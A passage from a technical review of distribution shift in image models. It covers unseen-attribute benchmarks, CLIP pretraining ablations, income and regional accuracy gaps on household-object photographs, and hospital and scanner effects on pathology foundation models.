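| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Three datasets test attribute generalization. Living17 has 17 kinds of animal and tests models on varieties of each kind that are missing from training. *BREEDS* (2020), which introduced Living17, also describes a dataset in which a model learns "arachnid" from barn spiders and scorpions and must then recognise ticks and tarantulas. NICO++ has 60 categories in six settings, such as grass, water and dim light, and some pairings of category and setting are missing from training. ImageNetBG has nine categories, and its test images show the objects against changed backgrounds.

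| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Standard training | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 27.7 | 33.1 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 78.2 |

A different algorithm came first on each dataset. On Living17, where each kind of animal has 100 test images, the best algorithm's gain is about five images. Yang and colleagues concluded that the field had made progress on spurious correlations and class imbalance but none on attribute generalization.

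The average loss of 0.4 points is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Living17 and ImageNetBG have no attribute labels, so the algorithms could balance only the classes, which were already the same size. Three reweighting algorithms therefore got exactly the same scores as standard training on both datasets. These results confirm that reweighting has no effect when classes are equal in size and attributes are unlabeled, but they do not show that other methods cannot help with the missing groups.

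### What "unseen" means for a pretrained model

A group can be missing from the reference data and still be common in the pretraining data. SubpopBench avoided this problem on Living17 by training its networks from scratch, so the score of 27.7 percent involves no pretraining. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) used pretrained networks and reported 48.0 percent for standard training on the same dataset. Pretraining probably accounts for most of the difference. But Living17 is drawn from ImageNet, and if the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, as is usual for this design, they had already been trained on labeled images of the supposedly unseen animals. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns of this kind of leak and recommends pretrained weights that contain less information about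 the test data.

The cleanest way to test how CLIP performs on a group missing from its pretraining data is to remove a group from that data and train the model again. Two experiments did this, and their results seem to conflict.

The earlier paper, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed only the web images most similar to the test sketches. It deleted every web image that was closer to a test sketch than that sketch's nearest match in ImageNet, so the remaining web data were no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is. In the main version of the experiment, which added ImageNet's photographs to the training data, accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14 percent on the sketches.

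Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style instead:

1. They labelled 19,000 random web images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous. Renditions included sketches, paintings and clip art.
2. They used these labels to train classifiers that could sort the rest, and set a strict threshold so that about 98 percent of the images accepted as natural really were.
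3. This left 57 million natural images from a web collection of about 200 million.
4. They trained CLIP on those images and compared it with CLIP models trained on the same number of images from other mixtures.

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.6 | 40.7 |
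| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |

Removing renditions from the training data barely changed accuracy on natural images but nearly halved it on renditions. The gap on renditions widened after the researchers also removed misplaced images from the test sets, with accuracy at 17.8 percent without renditions in training and 39.6 percent with them. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs alone would close the gap.

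The two results are compatible because the experiments removed different images from the training data. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifiers on one of the pruned datasets from the earlier study, they found that at least 6.4 percent of its images, more than 11 million, were still renditions. The model trained on that dataset had lost the sketches most like the test images, but it could still learn from sketches of other things. The test therefore required it only to combine a familiar object with a familiar style, whereas the style itself was new to the model trained only on natural images.

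### Combining familiar objects with a familiar style

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this distinction directly. They trained small CLIP models on photographs of every category, added different kinds of artwork (clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles), and tested all the models on sketches of the same categories.

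| Artwork added to the photographs | Accuracy on test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Other styles | 30.1 |
| Other styles, plus sketches of some other possible answers | 28.1 |
| Other styles, plus sketches of things that are not possible answers | 36.9 |
| Other styles, plus sketches of the tested categories | 44.3 |

Other styles helped even when the training data contained none of the sketches. Adding sketches of unrelated things raised accuracy further, from 30.1 to 36.9 percent. Together, the other styles and the unrelated sketches closed about 70 percent of the gap between the first row and the last. These results support the explanation for the earlier CLIP result, although these training sets had only about half a million to 10 million images.

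The third row is more surprising, since sketches of some categories made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches of others. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate the sketch style with the categories it had seen as sketches. This is the same problem as the cat in snow. If the training sketches include cats but no dogs, the sketch style becomes evidence against "dog". Sketches of things outside the list of possible answers teach the style without favouring any wrong answer on the list.

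Recombination failed almost completely for the doodles. A model trained with doodles of some categories recognised 50.7 percent of new doodles from those categories but only 1.7 percent of those from other categories. The researchers found that the model processed doodles with fewer of the internal features it used for other styles, so what it had learned about an object from photographs did not carry over well to doodles.

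### Is this the hardest subpopulation shift?

The raw scores in SubpopBench don't show whether missing groups make a dataset harder. Living17 has the lowest score under standard training, but it has 17 possible answers, so random guessing would score about 6 percent, compared with 50 percent on a yes-or-no task. Standard training scored 41.7 percent on CheXpert, a yes-or-no task with no missing groups. ImageNetBG had the third-highest score of the 12 datasets despite its unfamiliar backgrounds.

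Newer remedies have done better than those in SubpopBench. For example, To and colleagues keep a trained network's features and replace its final layer with 15 small classifiers. Each classifier stores a typical point, or prototype, for every class and assigns an image to the class with the nearest prototype. A penalty keeps the prototypes for the same class apart so that they can represent different groups within it.

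| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Longer standard training | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 53.3 | 63.0 |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| ImageNetBG | 86.4 | 88.1 |

The gain on Living17 is strong evidence against the claim that no method helps, although pretraining may have included the test animals. The gain on NICO++ is less convincing. SubpopBench keeps the missing pairings out of the training set but puts some of their images in the validation set, which To and colleagues use to train the prototypes, so their final classifiers may have learned from the groups that are supposed to be new. The same is true of last-layer retraining, which had the best score on NICO++ in SubpopBench.

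The NICO++ scores are also very coarse. Each group was meant to have 50 test images, but a score of 33.3 percent is impossible with 50 images, so the worst groups must be smaller. A few images could account for much of the difference between 33.3 and 50.0.

A fairer measure of difficulty is how much accuracy a model loses because the group was missing from training, which requires comparing it with a second model trained with the group included. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, make this comparison with a larger model, a CLIP vision transformer pretrained on 400 million captioned images. For each of five image collections, they fine-tuned the model on several types of image and tested it on a type left out of fine-tuning.

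They also divided the test images by how closely the pretrained model matched each one to its correct label before fine-tuning. They call the poorly matched images "out-of-pretraining", but the term describes images the model had learned badly, and similar ones may well have been in the pretraining data. An image's match with its label strongly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning, while its similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data predicted it only weakly.

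| Average accuracy (%) | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Best single fine-tuning method | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuned with the test type included | 91.0 | 75.8 |

The best method scored 27.6 points lower on the poorly matched images than on the well-matched ones. Much of that drop is because the poorly matched images are harder, since the model fine-tuned on the test type also lost 15.2 points. Leaving the test type out of training lowered the score by 6.3 points on well-matched images and 18.7 points on poorly matched ones.

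Most of this drop comes from one collection, TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera photographs. Leaving out the test type there lowered performance by 29.9 points on well-matched images and 63.3 on poorly matched ones. The average drops in the other four collections were only 0.4 and 7.6 points, respectively. A missing group can therefore be almost harmless or cause most of a model's errors, depending on how much of what the model has already learned applies to it, so attribute generalization as a whole is hard to rank against the other shifts. On the wildlife photographs, examples of the missing type made far more difference than any fine-tuning method.

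## Household objects across countries and incomes

Web collections contain few photographs from poor homes, and developers' data filters can remove some of those. A model may therefore recognise a kettle in a fitted kitchen but miss one beside an open fire.

### Dollar Street and GeoDE

Most measurements of this problem use Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from Gapminder, a Swedish educational foundation. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, count 38,479 photographs from 63 countries under 291 topics, such as "toothbrush" and "get water". Each photograph is labeled with the household's monthly income, which ranges from $26.90 to $19,671. The income is an estimate of consumption per adult, based on what the household reported and adjusted for local prices.

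*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards et al., 2023) explains that households photographed a given list of objects and supplied the labels. A label therefore records what a household showed when asked for an object such as a toothbrush. Researchers usually leave out subjective topics such as "next big purchase", which was a couch for one household and a cow for another.

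GeoDE is a newer collection of about 61,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object from six regions. Its contributors took and labelled their own photographs. The dataset records where each photograph comes from but not the household's income, and it includes outdoor objects such as buses and flags.

This line of work began with *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, a 2019 audit by DeVries, Misra and colleagues. They tested object-recognition systems on Dollar Street and found lower accuracy on household items from low-income countries. Accuracy differed between regions by up to about 20 percentage points. They suggested that both the objects and their surroundings vary between places, and also examined the use of English as the base language for collecting images.

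Region and income are hard to separate in Dollar Street. Gustafson and colleagues give these counts for the photographs they grouped by income:

| Number of photographs | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |
| The Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |

More than half of the African photographs come from low-income homes, and none of the European ones do. A gap between Europe and Africa on this dataset is therefore partly, and perhaps mostly, a gap between richer and poorer homes.

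### Why a model might miss a toothbrush

People clean their teeth with plastic brushes, chewing sticks and fingers (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, *Culture Affordance Atlas*, 2025). Households might label photographs of all three as "toothbrush".

A familiar object in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a plastic brush standing in a tin cup in a dark room, is an example of covariate shift.

The model's training data may contain no images of chewing sticks, or only images without useful captions. If people agree that a chewing stick counts as a toothbrush, the problem is missing coverage, and labelled examples would help.

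Most datasets would label a photograph of a finger "hand", even if the household uses fingers to clean teeth. This is concept shift, because the correct answer for the same image depends on whether "toothbrush" means a kind of object or whatever a household uses for that purpose.

These invented figures show how the three causes could combine. Suppose that all the toothbrushes in rich homes are plastic and that the model recognises 90 percent of them.

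| Photographs from poor homes | Share (%) | Accuracy (%) | Contribution to the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic brush in unfamiliar surroundings | 60 | 80 | 6.0 |
| Chewing stick | 25 | 20 | 17.5 |
| Finger | 15 | 0 | 13.5 |

Accuracy in poor homes is 53 percent, which leaves a gap of 37 points from 90 percent. Each contribution to this gap is the share multiplied by the shortfall from 90 percent. More photographs of plastic brushes in varied rooms could remove 6 points, and photographs of chewing sticks could remove another 17.5. Training on the households' own labels could remove the last 13.5, but the model would then call some fingers toothbrushes, which would be a mistake in most other uses.

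Nobody has published such a breakdown for Dollar Street, but disputed labels are common in it. *Atlas* used language models to name the object in each photograph and compare that name with the photograph's topic. The two did not match in 38.25 percent of cases on average. For example, clay pots and cooler boxes appear under "refrigerator", and charcoal appears under "toothpaste" in a home in Malawi and under "stove/hob" in a home in Togo.

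### What differs in photographs from poorer homes

Gustafson and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP on Dollar Street, using the dataset's own labels as captions. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among CLIP's top five. Accuracy was 25.7 percentage points lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones. Other models had similar drops, including one trained on a billion images.

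To look for causes, annotators compared about 14,000 photographs with three typical images of the same object. They marked what was distinctive about each photograph, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, background and lighting. The largest difference between income groups was in texture, which they marked for 10.2 percent of photographs from low-income homes and 2.0 percent of those from high-income homes.

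The researchers then calculated how strongly each factor went with CLIP's mistakes:

error ratio = [P(factor | error) − P(factor)] / P(factor)

In low-income homes, texture was a factor 2.7 times as often among the errors as among all the photographs. The figure was 2.2 times for objects partly hidden behind something and 1.9 times for darker lighting. In high-income homes, the factor most associated with errors was the object being too small.

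Texture cannot explain most of the gap. Even if CLIP had misclassified every low-income photograph marked for texture, correcting those errors would have raised its accuracy on low-income photographs by only 10.2 points. The result also depends on the typical images with which annotators compared each photograph. The researchers chose images that a conventional network had classified correctly with the most confidence, so some association between the marked differences and classification errors is to be expected.

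Training networks to rely less on texture has had mixed results. Gustafson and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on low-income photographs marked for texture from 25.2 to 29.3 percent, which would add only about 0.4 points across all low-income photographs. Richards and colleagues found that a network of this kind had a slightly larger gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street than an ordinary network, at 16.2 points compared with 15.2.

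Two simpler explanations, image resolution and the number of training images, had little support. The correlation between resolution and accuracy was below 0.05 for every model. For models trained on ImageNet, the correlation between the number of training images in a category and accuracy was only 0.10 to 0.22.

The second result does not rule out gaps in the training data, since a category with thousands of electric stoves and no charcoal ones would count as well represented. The test also excluded CLIP, whose training data are private. Resolution is only one aspect of image quality, and darker lighting was associated with errors on photos from low-income homes.

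Gustafson and colleagues also tested whether people in different regions disagree about the labels. In the first round, ten annotators from South East Asia disputed the labels of 2,476 photographs, or 18.1 percent. The researchers then showed these photographs to people in several other countries. Annotators from the photograph's own region rejected the label 49.1 percent of the time, and those from elsewhere 46.8 percent. (The paper gives 79 annotators from six countries in its main text and 44 from five in its appendix.)

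The researchers concluded that regional differences in meaning are not a significant source of variation in Dollar Street. This is reasonable evidence against the simple explanation that Nigerians accept a label that Americans reject. But the second round could not detect disagreements about labels that the first annotators had accepted. It also compared regions rather than incomes, and an office worker in Lagos may share more assumptions about kitchens with an office worker in São Paulo than with a farmer in rural Nigeria.

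Whatever the annotators' region, the high rate of disputes means that some of CLIP's apparent errors are probably answers that many people would accept. Annotators rejected the label in almost half of the second-round judgements, equivalent to about 9 percent of all the photographs in the study. The rate was 79.3 percent for toothbrushes, 83.5 percent for refrigerators and 88.4 percent for toilet paper, but only 10 percent for medication.

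### Progress on ImageNet and progress across regions

Richards and colleagues asked whether models that do better on standard benchmarks also do better on household objects around the world. They tested 98 models, from small networks trained on ImageNet to CLIP models trained on two billion captioned images. For each benchmark, they fitted a line to the models' scores and used its slope as the rate of progress.

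| Benchmark | Points gained per point on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 0.53 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.18 |
| Sketches | 1.37 |
| ObjectNet (unusual poses and backgrounds) | 1.46 |
| Renditions | 1.50 |

According to the paper's summary, progress on the standard shift benchmarks has been up to 2.5 times as fast as on geographic ones, though the ratio based on the slopes in the table is about 2.7 for Dollar Street. Between the weakest and strongest models, accuracy rose by 18.9 points on Dollar Street and 33.5 on GeoDE, compared with an average of 62.8 on the three shifted test sets.

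The accuracy gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest. Part of this increase is arithmetic, since a model that recognises almost nothing anywhere cannot have a large gap. But even among good models, ResNet-type networks had an average gap of 14.5 points, while the best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0. Neither more data nor larger models reduced the gap.

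The gaps were smaller on GeoDE, averaging 5.0 points for the ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model, and a model's ImageNet score did not predict the size of its gap. DINOv2, a medium-sized model trained without labels on an automatically curated collection of images, had the smallest gap on GeoDE, at 2.46 points, but its gap on Dollar Street was still large. Curation may help, but one model is not enough to separate its effect from that of the training method.

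The scoring may explain part of the difference between the two datasets. Models trained on ImageNet can answer only with ImageNet categories, so researchers have to match each Dollar Street topic to one. The match for "ceiling" is "tile roof", and the match for "medication" is "medicine cabinet". A model that recognises the object can still be marked wrong on such photographs, which would slow measured progress.

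Some of the matches also favour richer homes. "Washing clothes" becomes "washing machine" and "doing dishes" becomes "dishwasher", so the correct answer is "washing machine" even if the photograph shows a person scrubbing shirts in a basin. For these topics, the scoring adds to the gap between rich and poor. The scoring cannot explain the whole gap, because the CLIP models used Dollar Street's original labels and had large gaps too.

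### Retraining the last layer on Dollar Street

Richards and colleagues then took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on the training part of Dollar Street. They tested it on other Dollar Street photographs and on GeoDE.

| | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Regional gap before (points) | Regional gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 23.5 | 76.8 | 17.1 | 5.5 |
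| GeoDE | 65.4 | 77.0 | 4.9 | 1.6 |

The 53-point rise on Dollar Street is too large to come mainly from better recognition of objects in poor homes. Much of it is probably adaptation to the dataset's labels. A new last layer can learn to label any ceiling "tile roof" and a basin of clothes "washing machine". Labeling the basin this way would also reduce the gap between regions without making the model more useful to people who wash clothes by hand.

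The GeoDE result is better evidence of a general improvement because different people took those photographs for a different project. As with Waterbirds, the frozen features must already have contained the information needed.

The GeoDE test covered only 20 categories, including stoves, cooking pots, hand soap and bicycles, all of which shared ImageNet labels with Dollar Street. The model therefore had to recognise familiar categories in new photographs, which is easier than recognising objects that Dollar Street lacks. Retraining on a smaller set of labels may also have raised accuracy by making the model less likely to predict ImageNet's other categories.

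The experiment supports using representative data, but the 3.2-point improvement on GeoDE is a better indication of how well the benefit transfers than the 11.7-point improvement on Dollar Street. A stricter test would exclude whole countries and some kinds of object from retraining, and use labels that fit poor homes as well as rich ones.

### Changing the caption

In a 2023 study, Nwatu and colleagues measured how well CLIP retrieves Dollar Street photographs by topic. For a topic with N photographs, they took the N images that CLIP matched most closely with the topic's name and counted how many showed that topic. CLIP missed 86.5 percent of the photographs from the poorest quarter, whose incomes were below about $195 a month. Developers can change the words given to a zero-shot model like CLIP without retraining it.

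The share of "toilet paper" photographs that CLIP found rose sharply with income, from 7.3 percent in the poorest quarter to 36.7 and 69.9 percent in the middle two and 86.5 percent in the richest. Some photographs from poorer homes showed grass, leaves or newspaper, and Nwatu and colleagues note that CLIP would be expected to do poorly on these. They also found photographs that scored high for the wrong reason, such as one labeled "get water" that matched because it showed a puddle.

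*Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2024) tested different captions with a multilingual model. Translating the captions into a major local language made retrieval worse for lower-income homes in 35 of 39 countries. Adding a country's name to the captions worked better. When the names were of poor countries, retrieval from the poorest homes rose by 9.7 points to 31.2 percent, but retrieval from the richest fell by 22.5 points to 21.9 percent.

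These gains and losses are linked, since each search returns a fixed number of photographs and adding one pushes out another. The choice of country also mattered. For lower-income photographs from Africa, African country names raised retrieval by 9.4 points on average, while European names lowered it by 2.7. So the model had learned something about how objects differ between places that searches with the plain caption did not use. An application that knows the user's country could include it in the search, although a country's name is a poor guide to a particular household's income.

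*Atlas* replaces an object's name with a description of what the object does. A "bed" becomes "an object that provides a place to sleep", which also fits a straw mat. These descriptions reduced the retrieval gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2, but they also lowered CLIP's overall retrieval. CLIP returned photographs of cleaning equipment for "an object that provides a means to clean oneself", which was meant to describe toilet paper.

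Captions that combined an object's name with its function, such as "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better. With these captions, CLIP's match scores hardly varied with income, and retrieval improved markedly for poorer homes but fell slightly for richer ones. Since the model's weights did not change, part of the original gap must come from how the captions define the task.

### What newer models score

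The income gap has narrowed only slightly in newer models. *SigLIP 2* (2025) compares the SigLIP 2 model with its predecessor, SigLIP, on 21,000 Dollar Street photographs. SigLIP 2 was trained on a mixture of English and multilingual data, partly to improve cultural diversity. The table shows some of the results. The income gap is the difference in accuracy between the income level with the highest accuracy and the one with the lowest.

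| Model and size | Dollar Street accuracy (%) | Income gap (points) | GeoDE accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, base | 51.5 | 30.9 | 93.6 |
| SigLIP 2, base | 54.8 | 30.6 | 93.9 |
| SigLIP, large | 52.9 | 32.0 | 94.3 |
| SigLIP 2, large | 55.4 | 30.4 | 95.1 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 57.2 | 28.3 | 95.7 |

SigLIP 2 had the smaller gap in all eight pairs of models with the same size and image resolution, but by only 0.8 points on average. The paper describes the benefit as very minor or absent. Larger versions of SigLIP 2 generally had somewhat smaller gaps, which is more encouraging than the 2023 results on scale.

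These gaps are not directly comparable with CLIP's 25.7 points, because *SigLIP 2* counts only the model's first answer. It also matches 96 Dollar Street topics to ImageNet categories, so awkward matches may account for some of the gap and some of the low overall accuracy. On GeoDE, the largest model is wrong on 4.3 percent of photographs. Recognizing common objects from different regions is therefore nearly solved on average, but the measured gap between rich and poor homes remains large.

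*DINOv3* (2025), a paper on the successor to DINOv2, also reports worse performance for the lowest-income group, 23 percent below the highest-income group. The relative difference between Europe and Africa was over 14 percent, down from over 17 percent for DINOv2.

The newest result by income comes from *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict a model's accuracy on shifted data without examples of those data. In its test on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs, better models gained more accuracy on higher-income homes than on lower-income ones. But the incomes ranged only from $210 to $1,841 a month, which excludes all of the poorest and richest quarters in Nwatu and colleagues' 2023 study. The test therefore cannot show whether newer models have improved in the homes where CLIP did worst.

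No published test appears to report how accurately the chat models of 2026 name household objects from homes at different income levels. Related tests suggest that geographic differences persist in similar models. *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, could identify the city in street photographs. Their accuracy averaged 48.8 percent for richer cities and 41.7 percent for others. This test measures knowledge of places, and a model could recognise every object in a street without knowing the city.

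*Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) tested recent language models adapted to choose from a fixed list of labels. On everyday photographs, four such models scored 62.8 to 64.4 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for an older classifier trained for the task. Their errors were also three to five times as geographically clustered as the older classifier's, by a measure that corrects for overall accuracy. Most of the photographs came from the United States, so the result is limited evidence about poor homes elsewhere. Adding each photograph's coordinates changed the models' accuracy by less than half a percentage point, whereas country names had helped with Dollar Street.

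## Pathology images from different hospitals and scanners

Missing data could explain much of the income gap for household objects, but it is a weaker explanation in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue. The output of Virchow2, a pathology model pretrained on 3.1 million tissue slides, still depends partly on which hospital prepared a slide.

### How a slide gets a hospital's signature

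To make a slide, a technician preserves tissue in a fixative, sets it in wax, cuts a very thin slice and mounts it on glass. Two dyes then make the cells visible. Haematoxylin turns their nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. A scanner photographs the slide at high magnification, and software cuts the image into small squares called tiles.

According to *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), laboratories differ in how they fix tissue, how thickly they cut it and how they stain it, and batches of dye also vary. Scanners differ in colour, resolution, compression and image processing.

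The staining protocol and the scanner affect the image in different ways. The PLISM dataset contains images of neighbouring slices of the same tissue, stained with 13 protocols and scanned on seven devices. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026) reports that haematoxylin strength in these images depended mainly on the staining protocol, while eosin strength and colour similarity depended more on the scanner.

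The older benchmark for this shift is Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals, which used three types of scanner. Models must tell whether a tile contains cancer that has spread from the breast. Miller and colleagues used slides from this collection when they found that equally accurate models differed widely at a new hospital.

Most developers now start from a pathology foundation model, which learns from unlabelled image tiles to turn each tile into a list of numbers, called features. They usually freeze this model and train a small classifier on the features. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) explains that this kind of pretraining rewards a model for capturing any recurring pattern in the images. A hospital's staining is such a pattern, and the training doesn't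 mark it as irrelevant.

Most leading pathology models were trained on slides from one institution or a few health systems, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). Their training sets, though large, may therefore not include much variety in how laboratories prepare slides.

### The robustness index

The robustness index measures whether a model places a tile closer to tiles with the same disease or to tiles from the same hospital. Researchers use two versions of it. Both start the same way:

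1. Compute the features of every tile in a test set.
2. For each tile, find the k tiles with the most similar features.
3. Sort these neighbours by whether they share the tile's biological class, its hospital, both or neither.

Suppose the tile shows a tumour and comes from hospital A, and k is 10.

| Nearest neighbours | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 5 | 1 |
| Normal tissue | 3 | 1 |

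De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the first version. It divides the number of neighbours with the same class by the number from the same hospital:

R = (5 + 1) / (5 + 3) = 0.75

The second version belongs to PathoROB, a 2025 benchmark by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues. It ignores neighbours that share both properties or neither, because their closeness could have either cause. It also excludes tiles from the same slide. Let SO be the number of neighbours with the same class from another hospital, and OS the number with another class from the same hospital. Then

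RI = SO / (SO + OS) = 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25

In practice, both versions add up the counts over all tiles before dividing. R has no upper limit, while RI runs from 0 to 1. When SO equals OS, R is 1 and RI is 0.5. A score of 0.75 therefore means that the hospital dominates if the score is R, but that biology dominates if it is RI.

### Ten models and five hospitals

De Jong and colleagues tested ten public models on 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five medical centres. Virchow2 had an index of 1.2. The other nine scored below 1, including UNI2-h at 0.93, UNI at 0.88 and Phikon-v2 at 0.74.

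A simple classifier trained on the features identified the hospital with 93 to 99 percent accuracy and the cancer type with 69 to 83 percent. Each slide supplied ten tiles, so some of the hospital accuracy may come from recognising individual slides.

De Jong and colleagues then traced the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a tile the most common label among its neighbours. For each error, they looked at the neighbours that had the wrongly predicted label. They used only breast and colon cancer, for which all five hospitals had supplied slides, so a fifth of these neighbours would come from the tile's own hospital by chance. The share was higher for every model. For Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same hospital in more than 95 percent of cases.

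### What the correlation with data size supports

PathoROB covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Ebbert and Della Corte report in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) that Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models on PathoROB and found scores from 0.463 to 0.877. These scores use the second version of the index, so they are not comparable with de Jong and colleagues' figures. For example, UNI scored 0.88 in de Jong's study, which indicated that the hospital dominated, but averages 0.598 on PathoROB, which indicates that biology does. The two studies also used different images, so the change of formula is not the only reason the scores differ.

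Across the 20 models, robustness also had a correlation of 0.692 with the amount of pretraining data. If the models were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.36 to 0.87. The association is probably real, but it does not show that adding slides makes a model more robust. Models with more data also tend to be newer and larger, and several share a developer.

The relation is loose, as individual models show. The table gives some of Grisi and colleagues' results on PathoROB's Camelyon images, which come from two hospitals. The accuracies are for nearest-neighbour classifiers. DINOv2-B is a general image model trained on ordinary pictures.

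| Model | Pretraining slides | Accuracy on tumours (%) | Accuracy on hospitals (%) | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 177,000 | 98.3 | 92.7 | 0.842 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 98.8 | 95.7 | 0.806 |
| UNI2-h | Over 350,000 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.515 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 97.6 | 97.7 | 0.478 |
| Hibou-L | Over 1 million | 97.1 | 100.0 | 0.013 |
| Phikon | 6,000 | 95.5 | 100.0 | 0.009 |
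| DINOv2-B | None | 91.9 | 91.2 | 0.561 |

Hibou-L was trained on more than a million slides and has almost the lowest score. Phikon and Midnight-12k were both trained only on TCGA, a public collection from more than 140 institutions, yet their scores are far apart. So training on many slides or on slides from many hospitals is not enough by itself to produce a high score.

DINOv2-B had a higher index than 12 of the 20 pathology models in the study, but it was worse than all of them at recognising tumours. A high index means only that a model captures more about the biology than about the hospital, so a model can score high while capturing little about either.

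A newer model adds to the doubts about size. *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Caris Life Sciences, describes a model pretrained on about 575,000 slides from a single laboratory. The model averages 0.892 on PathoROB, compared with 0.861 for Virchow2. Li and colleagues grouped tiles by appearance and limited how many came from each group, so common tissue did not crowd out rare tissue. They also varied the stain colours artificially during training. They acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effects of these choices.

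### When the hospital signature affects a diagnosis

A model can encode which hospital an image came from without causing errors. Every model in the table also encodes enough information to recognise most tumours, and a classifier could in principle use only that information.

Whether a classifier relies on the signature a hospital leaves on its slides depends partly on the task data. Suppose hospital A supplies 90 malignant slides and 10 benign ones, and hospital B supplies the reverse. The signature is then useful evidence in training, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and hospital B's signature favours "benign" by 9 to 1. If the tissue in a slide from hospital B favours "malignant" by 5 to 1, combining the two gives odds of cancer of 5 to 9, a probability of 36 percent. The tissue alone would give 83 percent.

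analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes such an error from the PathoROB research. A model called a clearly malignant sample healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy ones.

Grisi and colleagues measured this effect by training simple classifiers on frozen features. They raised the correlation between hospital and diagnosis from 0 to 1 in steps, without changing the number of samples from each hospital or with each diagnosis. (The example above has a correlation of 0.8.) They tested the classifiers on balanced data and calculated how much of their above-chance accuracy they had lost, averaged over these correlations.

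On 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, the loss ranged from 6.5 percent for the model MOOZY to 24.5 percent for Prov-GigaPath. Losses were smaller when features reflected biology more than the hospital. Across the 20 tile-based models, robustness and resistance to this shortcut had a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 at familiar hospitals and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones.

Removing the shortcut does not guarantee good results elsewhere. When hospital and diagnosis were unrelated in training, the Prov-GigaPath classifier scored only 54.8 percent on biopsies from a new source, where guessing would score 50 percent.

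For this test, Grisi and colleagues used a new measure of robustness, because the index leaves out any tile with no SO or OS neighbours among its k nearest. On Camelyon, only 10 to 46 percent of tiles counted, depending on the model. Their robustness margin uses the five nearest neighbours of each type, however far away they are:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Here d_OS and d_SO are the average distances to the two types. If the average distance is 0.2 to same-class tiles from the other hospital and 0.3 to other-class tiles from the same hospital, the margin is 0.2. Virchow2's median margin was also 0.2, tied with one other model for the highest of the 20. But 12.9 percent of Virchow2's tiles still had a margin of zero or below, compared with 99.3 percent for Hibou-L.

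De Jong and colleagues doubt that a classifier can ignore the hospital completely. Hospitals treat different patients, so the features that reflect the hospital probably overlap with those that reflect disease. Logistic regression can learn which features to use, but they found that it was still more likely to misclassify tiles that the nearest-neighbour method had misclassified for hospital-related reasons.

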